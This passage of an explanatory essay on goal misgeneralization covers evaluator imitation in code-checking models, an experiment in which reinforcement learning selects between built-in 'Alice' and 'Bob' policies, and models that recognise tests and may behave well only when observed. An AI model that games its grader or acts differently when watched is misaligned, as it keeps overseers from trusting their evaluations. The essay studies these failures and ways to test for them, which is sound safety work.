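The usual success rate counts an agent that obeys an instruction to stop as a failure, so it can't distinguish obedience from an inability to reach the goal. A better test would push the agent off course in some runs and tell it to stop in others. A good agent would recover from the push and obey the instruction.

### Narrow robustness as a limit on harm

A robot arm that fails when two objects swap places is of little use in a kitchen, but it is also unlikely to carry out a harmful plan there. If an agent works only from familiar starting conditions, its designers know roughly when it can accomplish anything. It may be worth keeping some agents narrow on purpose, particularly if nobody has tested their goals from other starting conditions.

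A narrow range of starting conditions is an unreliable safeguard, though. An agent keeps acting outside that range, and a robot hand that closes on the wrong spot may still break something. The agent can also do harm within its range. And developers have good reason to remove the limit, as the robotics researchers did when they trained on rearranged scenes.

Training from a wider range of starts can create a different problem, because a policy that has learned to steer can pursue a wrong goal in a new room, which a policy that only replays a movement cannot do. Designers who widen the range of starts should therefore also vary whatever coincides with the goal. Singh and Kanjilal did both by placing objects at random, which varied the robot's task and broke the link between the object and its usual place.

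### When nobody can see where the cheese is

Moving the cheese works because the tester knows where it is. Friedl and colleagues consider tasks in which the tester doesn't know the right answer. In their example, a company trains a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels supplied by an engineer. Even if every label is right, a policy of reporting whether the code is correct fits the labels no better than a policy of reporting what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, where the engineer can't tell which policy is right.

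They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluator, because imitation earns the most reward.

The first result again concerns what may happen, and real training methods favour some outcomes over others. A tester can also create distinguishing levels artificially by planting subtle faults in code and recording them, but the planted faults may not resemble the ones nobody knows about. The theorems cover methods that depend only on behaviour, so evidence from inside the network could also help.

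### From small networks to frontier models

The definition of goal-environment ambiguity applies to networks of any size, but it doesn't determine whether a frontier model would learn the wrong one of two goals. Unlike the CoinRun agent, a frontier model learns from a vast amount of human text before it receives any reward, so it may already understand what the designer wants.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (July 2026) built language models in which they could observe this kind of choice, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on examples of two characters responding to the same science questions. Alice answers correctly if the question carries the label A and refuses if it carries the label B. Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

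They then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead favoured Bob. The model had not lost the ability to answer, so the fall to zero was not a capability failure. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

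A simple model explains why. Suppose the language model is a mixture of fixed policies with weights wᵢ, and training adjusts a number ηᵢ that controls each weight. If policy i earns an average reward rᵢ, then

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}, \qquad \frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that earn more than the average gain weight. If Alice earns 0.6 on questions labelled A and Bob earns 0, the average starts at 0.3, so Alice gains and Bob loses. How either of them behaves on questions labelled B plays no part.

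The researchers stress that the demonstration is artificial. They put both characters into the model, and neither character answers under both labels. In another experiment, they trained a model on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026, and it still refused every question labelled 2027. But none of the policies they had built into the model answered questions labelled 2027, so training could not have selected one that did.

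A more realistic model would also contain a character who answers under every label. On questions labelled A, this character would receive the same reward as Alice, so the rewards could not distinguish them. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in their simple model, when two policies are equally rewarded, the one that starts with more weight keeps gaining weight relative to the other. Much therefore depends on what a frontier model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. Ambiguous rewards may strengthen an existing tendency towards the intended goal, but they would strengthen a tendency towards a proxy in the same way.

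### Models that recognise a test

A mouse in a maze cannot know that the cheese was moved to test it, but Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that frontier models can tell artificial evaluations from real use. They also cite reports of models reasoning about what a grader would reward.

More tests of the same kind cannot show whether a model pursues the intended goal in general or only when someone is testing it. The two goals lead to the same behaviour in every run that the model recognises as a test, so trying more starting states does not help a tester tell them apart.

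A model could recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would in ordinary use, and some tests are so artificial that a capable model would almost certainly recognise them. But when a model recognises a test, good results no longer show whether it behaves well only when observed.

Testers can vary the signs of a test, just as they would vary the position of the cheese. They could take tasks that an agent has already carried out in real use, rebuild them in a sandbox, and run some copies with obvious signs of an evaluation and others with as few as possible. If the end states differed more between the two kinds of copy than between repeated runs of the same copy, the signs of a test would be affecting what the agent does. If the end states matched, the agent might still have recognized every copy as a test, and probes of its activations could help testers check for this.
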